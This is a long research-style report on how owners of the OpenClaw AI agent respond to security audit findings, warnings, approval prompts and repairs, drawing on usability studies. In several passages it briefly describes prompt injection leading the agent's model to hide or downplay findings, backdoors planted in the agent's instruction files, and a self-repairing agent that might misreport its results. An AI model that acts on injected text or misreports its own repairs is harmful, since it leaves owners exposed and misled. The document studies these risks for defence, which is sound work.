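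Warnings shown only when a setting changes would miss settings the owner never touches. An agent that has always run without a sandbox would trigger no warning, and neither would a cloud firewall that someone loosens elsewhere. If the agent edits the configuration for the owner, a warning printed in the agent's own shell may never reach the owner. The warnings would also cluster around installation. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which draws on OpenClaw users' accounts, found that users decided what the agent could reach during installation, not during later tasks. Installation is also when owners are most eager to get the agent running, so they may respond to repeated warnings with whatever answer dismisses them fastest.

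Many owners use OpenClaw only through a chat on their phone, and several tools already deliver the audit there. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) presents a skill called Aegis4All. When the owner types "safe check", the skill runs OpenClaw's official audit, adds its own checks of things like billing and backups, and returns a report with recommendations. The owner doesn't need a terminal but still has to remember to ask for the check.

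Scheduled audits can send owners the results without their having to run each check. Once installed, an add-on described in Remote OpenClaw's *Prompt Security Audit (openclaw)* runs both the plain and the deep audit daily and sends a summary by direct message or email. OpenClaw's *healthcheck*, a set of instructions for the agent, also recommends regular checks but requires the owner's explicit approval before the agent schedules any. A message sent only when there is a new finding would probably hold the owner's attention better than the same summary every morning. Infer similarly kept old faults out of code review.

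A chat message does not block anything, so the owner can scroll past it as easily as an engineer can skip a task. Its advantage is that the owner can reply. A newer copy of OpenClaw's *healthcheck* has instructions for the agent to offer numbered choices and ask before changing the machine, which would let an owner fix a problem the check finds without leaving the conversation. The participants in the phishing study who saw a box with no options had no such way to respond.

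If the agent's model summarizes the audit results, a malicious document could manipulate the model into omitting a finding or calling it harmless. The gateway could avoid this by sending fixed text without passing it through the model. The report could also reach the wrong people. If it were posted in Dana's family group, every member would learn where the weak points are, and if the agent accepts direct messages from everyone, a stranger might get the same list by typing "safe check".

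## Repeated warnings and false alarms

Suppose Dana, the invented owner with the network-bound gateway, schedules the audit to run every night and send the report by chat. The automatic repairs are already in place, so one critical finding and two warnings remain, and Dana receives the same three items every morning until the settings change. The first report may well lead to a repair. The tenth is less likely to, because people respond less and less to something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation.

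The usual explanation for habituation is that the brain forms a mental model of a stimulus when it first sees it, automatically compares later stimuli with that model, and responds less when they match. This happens without any decision, so an owner can agree that an open gateway is dangerous and still stop noticing the line that reports it. The response partly recovers after a rest, and it also recovers when the stimulus changes enough that it no longer matches the model.

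### How attention falls over days and weeks

Most early studies of habituation showed people many warnings in one sitting, which is not how people encounter them in practice. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, ran two longer experiments. In the first, participants viewed security warnings over a five-day working week while the researchers recorded their brain activity with functional MRI and tracked their eye movements. Habituation appears as a weaker neural response to a repeated image and fewer eye fixations.

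Attention declined over the week, recovering only partly between days. For Dana, this suggests that a night's gap between reports would slow habituation but not prevent it.

The second experiment measured behaviour over three weeks, as people installed apps on their own mobile devices and saw warnings about the private data each app requested. Participants heeded the warnings substantially less often as the weeks passed, but those whose warnings changed appearance from one showing to the next kept heeding them at a high rate. A university summary, BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), reports that the changes led people to heed warnings "20 percent more of the time", which could mean percentage points or a relative increase.

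The researchers added a symbol, turned the background red, or made the warning jiggle or grow as it appeared. They chose these four changes from twelve because they had held attention best in an earlier brain-imaging study. Moving the buttons can also help. In a 2007 laboratory study that Vance and colleagues review, users in risky situations ignored a warning less often when its buttons appeared in random positions.

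People can also miss a change in what a message says. Vance and colleagues summarise an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2013), which showed participants the same dialogue box in rapid succession and then changed its contents. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up a year later, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed immediately to a third. This is a problem for a nightly audit report, where a new critical finding may appear as one changed line in a familiar message. The report could put new findings first, or in a separate message with a different layout. OpenClaw's fixed identifiers would let developers vary the wording without breaking scripts that read the results.

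Neither of the long experiments involved repairs. A user who refuses an app loses only the app, whereas Dana would have to reconfigure a working gateway. Agent owners' attention probably also declines with repeated warnings, but varying the warnings may not help them to the same degree.

### When ordinary messages dull a new warning

Habituation can spread to warnings people have never seen. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested whether routine notifications make people less careful with a security warning that resembles them. They recruited 600 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to sort web images of Batman into drawings and photographs. Participants had ten seconds per image and believed mistakes would reduce their bonus.

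After each image, a small box showed the participant's score, and the participant had to click "continue". Once, a security message replaced the score box, and the task then ended. Half the participants saw this message after their first image, before any score box. The others saw it after their fifteenth, having dismissed 14 score boxes. The message was one of four imitations of real Firefox dialogues, two that looked much like the score box and two that did not. A fifth group saw a picture of a yellow duck instead.

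The message most like the score box was a request for the user's location. About 25 per cent of participants accepted it when it came first and about 46 per cent when it came fifteenth, an odds ratio of 2.60 (confidence interval 1.20 to 5.62). For a request to install a browser extension, the rate rose from about 25 to 39 per cent, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.89 to 4.24) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The two dissimilar messages, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, showed no reliable change.

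Across the four messages, participants also moved the cursor about 37 per cent faster when the message came fifteenth. The researchers treat this as a sign of reduced attention. Participants did not dismiss the duck reliably faster when it came later, which makes tiredness or practice at closing boxes a less likely explanation.

The evidence that visual similarity causes the effect is weaker than the evidence that the effect exists. Only about 3 per cent of people accepted the program download when it came first, so the experiment had little power to detect a change. Reaction times to that message also fell (p = 0.021), although the researchers describe the drop as no different from zero. They acknowledge that people may have become absorbed in the task, and that the boxes arrived faster than notifications normally do. A follow-up under the same title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), adds two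 field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It reports that the effect can occur even when people consciously distinguish warnings from notifications, and that it is weaker when the two look different or require different responses.

Agent owners meet both conditions for this effect. In a chat app, an audit report looks like a calendar reminder or a notice that an errand is done, and the owner handles it the same way, by reading it or scrolling past. An owner who gets 30 routine messages a day from the agent may have learned to skim them before the first security finding arrives.

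### What browser users did with 25 million warnings

*Alice in Warningland*, a field study by Akhawe and Felt (2013), contradicts what many security experts used to say, that people end up ignoring every warning. Akhawe and Felt used the browsers' own usage statistics to count how often people clicked through a full-page warning to the site behind it. The warnings were about malware, phishing and failed SSL checks, in which the browser cannot confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site.

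| Warning | Firefox: clicked through | Chrome: clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most users turned back. The Firefox SSL figure comes from people testing a pre-release version, and the others come from users of the standard versions. All of them had agreed to share usage data. Akhawe and Felt suspect that such people are less cautious than average, in which case the true clickthrough rates would be lower.

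Nearly all malware and phishing warnings are correct, but an SSL warning can result from either an attacker intercepting the connection or a mistake by the website's administrator. Earlier researchers had found that a fifth of the thousand most popular SSL sites set off a false warning. In the study, Chrome users saw 16.7 million SSL warnings, compared with 6.4 million malware and phishing warnings combined. Because SSL warnings were both more frequent and less reliable, the comparison cannot show whether frequency or unreliability does more to make people click through.

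Users may be more likely to ignore warnings they do not find credible. The weekly click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning ranged from 11 to 25 per cent, even though the warning's design did not change. Akhawe and Felt attribute this variation to the sites involved. When a well-known site loaded an advertisement from a malicious address, Chrome warned about the whole page, and visitors who trusted the site may not have believed the warning. Firefox blocked the advertisement without showing a warning, and its click-through rate hardly changed.

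The large gap between Firefox and Chrome in click-through rates for SSL warnings has several possible causes. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. Firefox would record one click-through out of two warnings (50 per cent) and Chrome nine out of ten (90 per cent), although the person behaved identically. Chrome also refused to let users past SSL errors on some important sites, which removed warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this refusal could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

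Extra clicks seem to make little difference. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning and Chrome only one, but about 85 per cent of the Firefox users who reached the last step completed it. Most people apparently decide once to proceed and then click through the remaining steps.

Chrome's SSL data also contain signs of habituation. The most common error, a certificate from an unknown issuer, made up 56 per cent of the warnings, and users clicked through 82 per cent of them. Expired certificates made up 18 per cent, and users clicked through 57 per cent of those. Users got past half of the unknown-issuer warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt read this as warning fatigue, though they note that an expired certificate may be more surprising because the site worked before.

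Some people who clicked through a warning were paying attention. In a fifth of cases, Firefox users who opened the final dialogue unticked the box that would have made their exception permanent. Clicking through can therefore be a deliberate choice by someone who thinks the warning is wrong or the risk is small.

The most worrying result for agents is that Linux users, who tend to be technical, clicked through 35 per cent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9 per cent for Windows users, even though Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The pattern does not hold for every warning, since Windows users ignored Chrome's malware warning more often than Linux users did. But agent owners also tend to be technical, and some may be too confident that they can tell which audit findings matter.

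### Wrong findings and irrelevant findings

People use "false alarm" for two problems. A wrong finding reports a fault that does not exist. For example, if the owner has deleted the authentication setting from the file but not yet restarted the gateway, the audit may report missing authentication even though the gateway still requires a token. An irrelevant finding describes the setting correctly, but the owner has good reason to keep it, as with a private family chat that is open on purpose.

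Incorrect and irrelevant findings both waste the owner's time and probably teach the owner that findings can be ignored. Developers can correct a wrong rule once for all users, but relevance depends on what each owner intends, so either the rule has to account for more of the situation or the owner has to record that the risk is acceptable. Greater accuracy does not solve the problem of irrelevant findings. Facebook's developers ignored Infer's overnight list even though the Infer team believed that most of the reports were correct.

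Owners can also misjudge whether a finding is relevant. Dana may dismiss the finding about the short token, thinking that only the family uses the home network and forgetting the visitors who have the Wi-Fi password. A developer who counted every ignored finding as a false alarm would record Dana's mistake as a fault in the audit.

Even an accurate check produces mostly irrelevant findings when the danger is rare. Let *b* be the share of installations where a setting really puts the owner at risk, and *f* the share of the remaining installations that the rule also flags. If the rule catches every dangerous case, the share of its findings worth acting on is

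*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

If *b* is 5 per cent and *f* is 20 per cent, both invented figures, about 21 per cent of the owners who receive the finding need it. Halving *f* raises that share to about 34 per cent. The developers could lower *f* by checking whether a stranger can reach the gateway, but the answer often depends on firewalls and routers that the audit cannot inspect.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a static analyser for AI agents on OpenClaw's code and obtained 680 findings. An automatic step classed 615 (90.4 per cent) as likely false positives. Of the remaining 65, the paper lists 31 as confirmed and 34 as needing manual review. The raw list therefore contained about one confirmed problem in every 22 findings.

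Most of the 615 findings were accurate but irrelevant. They concerned the privileges of OpenClaw's extensions, which are extensive because the developers chose to trust installed plugins. These findings count as false positives only if one accepts that choice, and an owner who installs plugins from strangers might not. Of the 65 remaining findings, 58 concerned credentials, such as passwords written into code, and seven concerned unsafe ways of running programs, including a skill that downloads a script from the internet and runs it immediately.

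Nian and colleagues scanned source code, not installed settings, so the 90 per cent is not a false-alarm rate for `openclaw security audit`. No comparable figure for the audit appears to exist. The audit probably produces some irrelevant findings, because it warns about settings that are defaults or that users chose deliberately. But many of its rules test combinations of settings, which should reduce the number of irrelevant findings.

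### Approval prompts in coding agents

The best evidence on how people respond to repeated security questions from an AI agent comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. These prompts concern single actions rather than lasting settings, and most of the users write software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of the prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent and suggested that many users were approving by reflex.

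A high approval rate does not establish that. Let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *r* the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses, and *m* the share of dangerous prompts that the user approves. Then

approval rate = (1 − *d*) × (1 − *r*) + *d* × *m*.

If 3 per cent of prompts are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses exactly those approves 97 per cent. Someone who refuses 3 per cent at random, without reading any, has the same approval rate but lets through nearly all the dangerous commands. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents. Users therefore do not approve everything, but they may reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how they judge danger.

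Measuring *m* requires planting dangerous requests. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

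This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. The decline fits habituation, although people who approve quickly also get through more prompts, which could explain part of it. The testers had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own work. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. Even so, the prompts would offer much protection only if careful reviewers were far more common among real users than among these testers.

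People can do better when the prompts are few and clear. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The study took about 11 minutes on average. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each of the assistant's 18 actions. They approved 94 per cent of the actions that their task required but only 40 per cent of those that went beyond it. Among the actions that went beyond the task, they approved 88 per cent of requests to phone the airport about a flight but 21 per cent of requests to announce publicly that the user was travelling.

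Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and seven of the 18 actions were overreaching, so participants had frequent reason to refuse. The session was also too short for much habituation. Someone using a coding agent all day may read dozens of harmless commands before a dangerous one. Even in Yan's study, two in five of the overreaching actions went through.

Repeated prompts can also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, according to Anthropic. Five per cent allow any command, and another 43 per cent allow interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial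 agents and found that four relied on frequent approval prompts at least some of the time.

OpenClaw's default of running commands without asking at least avoids this fatigue. If an owner responds to the audit's warning about unrestricted commands by requiring approval for each one, the finding should disappear from the report. But the owner then faces a stream of prompts, and if they respond as Anthropic's testers did, they will still let most dangerous commands run. A short list of permitted commands, with prompts only for the rest, would take less of the owner's attention.

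## Understanding a finding, fixing it and keeping it fixed

An owner who notices a finding still has to understand it, change the right setting and leave it changed. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin had ten people attempt the first two steps with Aegis4All, the chat-based audit skill the paper presents. This appears to be the only published study of non-technical people repairing an OpenClaw installation.

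### Ten beginners and an OpenClaw installation

None of the participants had studied or worked in computing. Two rated themselves as basic office users and eight as comfortable with everyday tasks. Following a script, each participant typed "safe check" to get an audit report, "inject rules" to have the agent write safety rules into its own instruction files, and "show guide" to read how to fix the problems. They then applied the fixes and ran the scan again. Aegis4All starts from 100 points and deducts seven for a failed critical check, four for a high-severity one and three for a lesser one. It deducts half as much if the check produces only a warning.

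All ten participants ran the scan without help and tried at least one fix. Every participant's score improved, and the average rose from 67.75 to 83.30. Six people completed the repairs and four completed some of them. All six who finished were among the seven who said they had basically understood the guides, while the other three found the guides confusing. If understanding made no difference, a split this extreme would occur by chance in only about one in 30 studies of this size.

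Participants reported their understanding after the task, though, and someone who has just got stuck is more likely to call the instructions confusing. Zheng and colleagues conclude that beginners struggle to interpret the guidance rather than to operate the tool. That seems right, since nobody failed to run the scan.

The script covered two of the six steps from warning to lasting repair: running the check and noticing the result. Seven of the ten participants then understood the guides, and six of those seven made the full repair, for an overall rate of 60 per cent. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. It would also be lower among ordinary owners, because many of them would never type "safe check". The study had no long-term follow-up. It also had no control group, so the same people might have done as well with OpenClaw's own audit.

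Aegis4All also measured its effect with its own score. A rise of 15.55 points is roughly what two critical repairs add, but the score does not measure whether a stranger can still get in. In the researchers' own trial on two computers, a Linux machine's score rose from 58 to 76 after fixes to private messages, group chats and logging. The list of fixed items does not include the disabled sandbox or the API keys stored in plain text, both of which had failed the first scan. On a Windows machine, two automated actions raised the score from 62.5 to 76.5. One tightened the rules for pairing other devices, and the other added a file that lists what version-control software should leave out. That file helps only if the owner uses such software on that folder, yet the two actions apparently earned the same number of points under the scoring rules.

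Participants seem to have believed the findings but doubted their own ability to deal with them. In the questionnaires, they rated their trust that the reported problems were real at 4.4 out of 5. Their confidence in changing a configuration rose from 2.4 to 2.9, which was still the lowest score among the eight knowledge and attitude items.

### A browser warning that people obeyed without understanding

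Browser developers have tested wording and design on far more people. Most users in *Alice in Warningland* clicked through Chrome's old SSL warning, which was titled "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and discussed operating systems and security credentials. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, replaced it with "Your connection is not private" and one sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. On a readability formula, the old text scored at an eleventh-grade level and the new text between sixth and seventh grade. The researchers wanted people to understand the warning or, failing that, to turn back.

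In a survey that tested understanding, internet users saw mock warnings and gave 7,537 answers. One question asked what might happen if the user ignored the warning while checking email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, and the wrong one was that the computer might get malware. With the old Chrome text, 37.7 per cent answered correctly, and with the new text 49.2 per cent did. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. A second question asked which data a hacker might see. Most people chose "All of the above" whichever warning they had read, although only data on the site in question was at risk.

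The researchers then randomly assigned some users of pre-release versions of Chrome to different warnings and measured how many turned back. Each group saw between 4,000 and 4,700 warnings.

| Text | Design | Turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new design had a bright blue button for going back to safety, and it showed the link for continuing to the site only after the user clicked "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, because it makes the recommended choice obvious even to people who don't read. When Chrome adopted the grey version for everyone, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37 to 62 per cent, and several months later it was still 61 per cent. Novelty therefore probably explains little of the gain.

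So clearer text alone raised adherence by about one percentage point, and the design raised it by another 26. Developers of agent audits can only partly copy that design. Leaving a website is always the cautious choice and takes one click, so users can do it without knowing what SSL is. An audit could promote file-permission repairs the same way, but the right repair for Dana, the invented owner with the network-bound gateway, depends on whether the laptop still needs access. A prominent button might get Dana to act sooner, but Dana would still need to understand the finding to choose the right repair.

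Better understanding may still be possible. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a later Firefox message with a section headed "What can you do about it?" and plainer language in the additional details. Mozilla wanted users to understand the message and make safe choices, and reports that it met its goals.

### Security advice for programmers

Someone who runs `openclaw security audit` reads plain text in a terminal. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested a warning in that setting. They modified PyCrypto, a Python encryption library that programmers often use in ways that work but are insecure. When a program used a weak method, the modified library printed a warning in the console and suggested replacement code.

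The researchers recruited experienced Python developers, mostly by emailing contributors to public projects, and did not mention security in the invitation. They randomly assigned participants to the ordinary or the modified library. Everyone had two tasks, to encrypt some text and to create and safely store an encryption key. The analysis covers the 53 people who finished and gave serious answers.

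The warning appeared in 11 cases, and in eight of them (73 per cent) the developer then made the code secure. With the ordinary library, there were 22 cases in which the same warning would have appeared, and only one ended with secure code. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.01) despite the small numbers. Of the three developers who left their code insecure after seeing the warning, one tried to suppress it and two ignored it.

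The suggested code did not always work as intended. Five of the eight successful developers chose a different secure setting from the one in the example, and at least two people seem to have had trouble getting the example to run. The warning did help people judge their own work. In the encryption task, everyone who saw it judged correctly whether their final solution was secure, against 66 per cent in comparable cases without it.

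This is the best evidence that a console message can cause a repair, because the control group shows how rarely people fix such faults unprompted. However, the setting favoured repair. Participants had written the code minutes earlier and nobody depended on it, so they could change a line with almost no effort or risk. They were also seeing the warning for the first time, so they had not yet become used to it. Nearly four in five of those who started with the modified library dropped out, compared with just over half of the others, although only five of the dropouts had seen a warning.

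The library also missed many faults. Across both groups, the warning applied to 24 of the 44 insecure solutions, so even a well-written message could not have helped with the other 20. About half of all solutions were secure with the modified library (50.7 per cent), compared with 26.9 per cent in the control group.

### What a finding should contain

Gorski and colleagues gave each warning seven parts: a warning sign, the cause, the file and line, the consequence, replacement code, a way to silence the warning, and links to background reading. Most of these also apply to an agent audit, and the studies above suggest why each is needed.

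The consequence should state who could do what. The browser survey showed that people can read a security warning and still be wrong about where the danger comes from, and the phrase "insecure configuration" would give an owner even less information. Naming the exact setting saves the owner from searching for it, as Dana would have to do for the network binding. A command the owner can copy also reduces the chance of mistakes, provided it runs exactly as written.

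A finding about a running system also needs to include what the fix may break. The console warning for programmers did not include this, presumably because the code was not yet in use. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) describes administrators who have a good security guide and the tools to apply it, but who apply only the rules they are sure about, or none, because they fear breaking something. It proposes identifying in advance which rules break functions, so that the administrator can apply the rest.

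The administrators' fear is reasonable. *Talos* (2017), a study of quick responses to software vulnerabilities, found that configuration changes that could block a vulnerability often disabled a whole module. In one case, the published workaround turned off every type of authentication because no narrower option existed. An owner who has been through something similar will want to know what they will lose by applying a fix, and may assume the worst if the finding leaves this out.

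Here is an invented finding of the vague kind:

```text
WARN  Gateway exposure detected. Harden your network configuration.
```

Dana cannot tell from this whether the danger comes from the internet or the next room, which setting to change, or whether the laptop will still connect afterwards. A better version might read:

```text
WARN  Other devices on your network can connect to this agent.

Risk     Anyone on the network who learns or guesses the gateway
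         token can make the agent run commands on this computer.
Setting  gateway.bind is "lan"
Fix      openclaw config set gateway.bind loopback
         openclaw gateway restart
Effect   Your laptop will no longer connect directly. To keep using
         it, set up Tailscale Serve or an SSH tunnel first.
         Your WhatsApp group will keep working.
Check    Open the control page from the laptop. It should not load
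         at the old address.
Undo     Set gateway.bind back to "lan" and restart.
```

The restart and the check are included because correcting the file does not always close the gateway. Dana may still decide to keep the binding, but would then know that only the short token keeps visitors out.

The longer version sacrifices brevity. Felt and colleagues found that the standard advice on warnings conflicts, because a text can hardly be brief and simple while also being specific and complete. They chose brevity, and suspect that a longer or more technical text might have explained more. One compromise for a terminal report is to make the first line sufficient for someone who reads nothing else. Twenty findings of this length would still be too many, so the audit could print the full version only for the most urgent ones.

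Testing the wording on owners would also make sense. *Listen to Developers* (2020) criticises earlier warnings for programmers because their designers relied on research about ordinary users and on the opinions of security experts, without asking programmers. OpenClaw's owners range from professional developers to people like the ten in the Aegis4All study, and the same text may not suit both.

### Repairs that only need approval

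Software can also prepare the repair and leave the owner to accept or reject it. GitHub's Dependabot does this for dependencies, which are other people's code that a project uses. When someone discovers a vulnerability in a dependency, Dependabot can open a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can merge with a click.

*Securing Dependencies* (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,195 of these security updates in 978 actively maintained JavaScript projects. Developers merged 57 per cent of them. Of 4,978 individual vulnerabilities, merged updates fixed 53.5 per cent, developers fixed 30.3 per cent by hand, and 16.3 per cent remained open. Developers merged about half of the Dependabot fixes within a day, whereas half of the manual fixes took at least six weeks.

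Some of that difference in speed arises because manual fixes more often involved a major new version of the dependency, which is more likely to break things. But Dependabot's proposals probably served as reminders for some of the manual fixes, since in about 15 per cent of them the developer moved to exactly the version it had suggested even though a newer one was available.

Mohayeji and colleagues found 213 explanations that developers gave for their responses. Compatibility problems accounted for 28 per cent and unused dependencies for 18 per cent. An agent owner might similarly object that a fix will break something or that a finding is irrelevant.

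Trust in the repair seems to matter a great deal. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers merged only 32 per cent of the pull requests from an earlier bot, Greenkeeper, partly because they suspected that the updates would break their code and partly because there were too many requests. In the 1,823 projects it covers, developers merged about 70 per cent of Dependabot's routine updates and 75 per cent of its security updates. The study included only popular projects that had already merged at least ten Dependabot requests, so these rates are probably higher than usual. Even among these projects, 11.3 per cent had abandoned Dependabot for alternatives.

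Most of the 131 developers surveyed said they merge an update quickly if it is safe. Many rely on automated tests to decide. One almost never looked at the update requests because nearly all of them passed the tests. An agent owner has no such tests. OpenClaw could supply a simple one by applying a change on trial, asking the owner to confirm from their usual device that everything still works, and restoring the old setting if no confirmation arrives within ten minutes. That would remove much of the risk of closing a gateway remotely.

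A study of Java projects suggests that projects can fix vulnerabilities without being prompted by a security message. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how long projects took to adopt a fixed version of a vulnerable dependency after its release. They distinguish Dependabot's security updates, which respond to a published vulnerability, from its version updates, which propose every new version.

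| Dependabot in use at the time | Adoptions | Median delay | Over 90 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 993 | 110.6 days | 52.9% |
| Security updates | 542 | 73.2 days | 46.9% |
| Version updates | 142 | 10.4 days | 31.0% |

Projects that turn on version updates are probably better maintained in other ways, so the table does not show how much Dependabot itself speeds up the adoption of fixes. The table also covers only the 1,677 cases in which the researchers observed a project adopting the fix, out of 44,450 in which a project depended on vulnerable code.

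Hasan and colleagues also read a sample of 171 pull requests and issues connected with these fixes, and only 7 per cent mentioned the vulnerability. Most projects became safer through routine dependency updates. This suggests building configuration repairs for agents into something owners already do, such as installing a new version. But nearly a third of the fixes adopted with version updates were still more than three months late, because someone had to merge the pull request.

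### When the agent repairs itself

With Aegis4All, the agent that needs securing carries out some of the repairs. The skill groups its six guides by how much the agent may do. The agent can bind the gateway to loopback and replace its token, move API keys out of the main configuration file, and restrict who may send it messages. It only gives advice on billing and software updates. It refuses to move the gateway to a separate account with fewer rights, because that would stop the gateway and cut off the conversation in which the owner is giving instructions.

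The first group includes changes to binding and tokens, which OpenClaw's own `--fix` does not change. An agent is better suited to making them because it can ask what the owner wants. Dana could explain that the laptop needs access, and the agent could set up a private connection before closing the old one. The agent could also explain an unfamiliar term in the same conversation, which might have helped the three participants who found the guides confusing.

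The refusal is sensible, but it left an important fault in place on the Windows test machine. The first scan found the gateway running as administrator, and the researchers deferred the repair. The owner would have to make that repair alone, and it is among the harder ones for a beginner.

A model can also introduce one fault while correcting another. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) measured this for infrastructure as code, the files that describe how to set up servers and networks. Language models repaired these files over several rounds while a scanner checked their security. In 823 of 5,968 cases (13.8 per cent), at least one security setting got worse. Most of these were artefacts of the measurement, and a stricter count leaves 194 cases, or about 3 per cent. Networking accounted for 43 per cent of the regressions in the strict count, more than any other category. The files are not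 agent configurations, but the result is a good reason to rerun the complete audit after a repair instead of checking only the original finding.

If malicious text in a web page or message has manipulated the agent, the owner may be asking a compromised program to repair itself. Aegis4All's "inject rules" command adds 146 lines of safety rules to the instruction files that the agent reads at the start of each session. These rules can improve the agent's behaviour, but the model may fail to follow them. A loopback binding stays in force regardless of what the model does. Attackers also want to write to these files. Zheng and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers planted lasting backdoors in an agent's workspace with a 95.5 per cent success rate. An owner who is used to seeing the agent add long blocks of rules may not notice a hostile addition.

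Aegis4All shows a summary and asks for approval before it writes the rules. This is a weak safeguard if owners approve requests as readily as the coding-agent testers who approved most of the dangerous commands. It would be safer for the agent to explain the finding and propose a change, and for an ordinary program to save a copy of the old configuration, apply the change from a fixed list and rerun the audit. This would prevent the model from inventing a repair or misreporting the result.

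### Whether repairs last

No published study appears to have tracked agent owners' settings after a fix. Software projects are easier to study because they keep a record of every change, and those records suggest that people seldom reverse a fix they have accepted. Mohayeji and colleagues observed projects for a year and found none that rolled back a merged Dependabot security update.

*Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) compared Linux kernel patches written with and without tool support. Developers later reverted 2.81 per cent of the patches written without tools, 0.27 per cent of those that fixed a tool's warning and 0.32 per cent of those generated from standard patterns. The tools may have handled simpler problems, so the comparison does not show that automation makes a fix more durable. The study also counted only reversals that developers announced in a standard form,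 so it would miss cases where someone restored the old code without saying so.

When reversals happened, they often came late. The median delay was 60 days for patches written without tools and 250 days for those that fixed tool warnings. *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024) documents a security fix from September 2019 that developers withdrew in April 2020 because it conflicted with another function that used the same data. A check a week after the repair would have found the fix still in place.

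Agent settings are probably less stable than these figures suggest. A kernel patch is reviewed before it is accepted, and reversing it leaves a public trace, whereas Dana can undo a repair in seconds, without telling anyone, when the laptop fails to connect before a meeting. An owner can also undo a repair unintentionally, for example by restoring an old backup or recreating a container with the original command. The agent may also reopen the gateway if someone asks it to "make the laptop work again".

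A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each month a share *h* of the repaired installations become unsafe again, and that owners repair a share *r* of the unsafe ones. In the long run, the share that is safe settles at

*r* / (*h* + *r*).

If *h* is 5 per cent and nobody checks again, only about 54 per cent of repairs survive a year. If repeated audits lead owners to repair half of the lapsed installations each month, the share of safe installations settles at about 91 per cent. If they repair only a tenth, it settles at about 67 per cent. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a single audit at installation can lose much of its value within a year.

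Owners can also lower *h* by dealing with the reason for the risky setting. Dana opened the gateway to reach it from a laptop. If the repair only closes the gateway, Dana will still need that access, and the quickest way to get it is to open the gateway again. If Dana sets up Tailscale Serve and confirms that the laptop connects through it before closing the gateway, Dana has much less reason to reopen it.

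## Setup wizards and risk acknowledgements

A setup wizard writes settings, which take effect whether or not the user understands them. It may also ask the user to accept a risk, but accepting it doesn't change the settings. Dana, the invented owner from earlier sections, got into trouble by departing from the values that OpenClaw's quick setup writes. Those values would have limited the gateway to connections from its own machine and given it a randomly generated token.

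### The settings that OpenClaw's setup writes

In July 2026, OpenClaw's terminal setup opened with a choice between QuickStart and Advanced. QuickStart fills in most settings itself, and Advanced shows every step. OpenClaw's *Onboarding (CLI)* gives these QuickStart values:

| Setting | Value in QuickStart |
|---|---|
| Network binding | Loopback |
| Gateway authentication | A generated token, even on loopback |
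| Exposure through Tailscale | Off |
| Telegram and WhatsApp direct messages | Only from senders on a list |
| Conversations with different people | Kept separate |
| Tools | The "coding" profile |

The messaging setting is stricter than pairing, the usual default. QuickStart fills the list by asking for a Telegram user ID or a phone number. This question suits beginners, who know their own phone number even if they have no opinion on access policies.

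In the Advanced flow, the user chooses the port, the binding, the type of authentication and whether to use Tailscale. OpenClaw's *Onboarding reference* recommends keeping the token even on loopback, and turning authentication off only if the user trusts every program on the machine.

Some of the preselected answers favour convenience over security. The wizard stores API keys and the gateway token as plain text unless the user chooses to store only a reference to them. OpenClaw's list of settings the wizard typically writes does not include the sandbox or command approval, so a new installation probably keeps the permissive defaults for both.

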